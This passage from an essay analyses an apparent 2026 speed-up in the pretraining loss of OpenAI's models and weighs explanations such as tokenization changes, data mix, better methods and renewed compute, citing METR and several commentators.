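Most of the improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model, and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and one year at the second.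 The speed-up depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as four to ten times.

The 2026 break in the loss is probably real, because the fall is so large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is an artefact of measurement, but mentions that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. How the text is split matters because the loss is an average per token. A passage with a total error of 90 has an average loss of 0.90 if it is split into 100 tokens and 1.00 if it is split into 90. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this change can't explain a break in 2026.

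We can't tell from the record whether OpenAI's models now learn more from each token. In the scaling law, a lower loss can come from more weights, more tokens, or a better training method that reduces B, and the loss alone doesn't show which of these changed. With the corrected exponent, halving B has the same effect as training on 6.7 times as many tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against the amount of computation. That would help, but plotting it against the number of distinct training tokens would be more useful here.

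The kind of data matters too. The test consists entirely of code, so a model trained on a larger share of code should do better even if it learns no more efficiently. Raschka suggests that some of the gains in pretraining may come from this sort of adjustment.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and in March 2026 it finished a model that its president described as two years of research coming together. Once the problems were solved, the company could quickly use computing power that it had been unable to put into pretraining before. Mowshowitz's reading of the chart fits this, since GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, nearly three years older. On this account, better methods and more computation both contributed, and the fast rate might last only until OpenAI has caught up.

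Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives this some support. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's hardly moved. The two companies used different test sets, so the curves aren't directly comparable.

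A model with a lower loss also isn't necessarily better at learning something new. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became far better at programming while their loss barely changed, and Mowshowitz credits the improvement to training after pretraining. According to Techkoll, Kaplan likewise found that trial-and-error training greatly improved Anthropic's models with almost no effect on the loss. Conversely, two general measures of ability that combine many tests show no break in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working on a problem, which the loss doesn't measure.

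OpenAI's test set would be more useful if the company reported the loss separately for the beginning, middle and end of long files. A company's private code presumably contains functions and conventions that appear nowhere else, so a model has to learn them as it reads. The separate losses would show how quickly each model does this. If two models had the same average loss, the loss of the one that learned faster in context would fall more steeply from the beginning of a file to the end.
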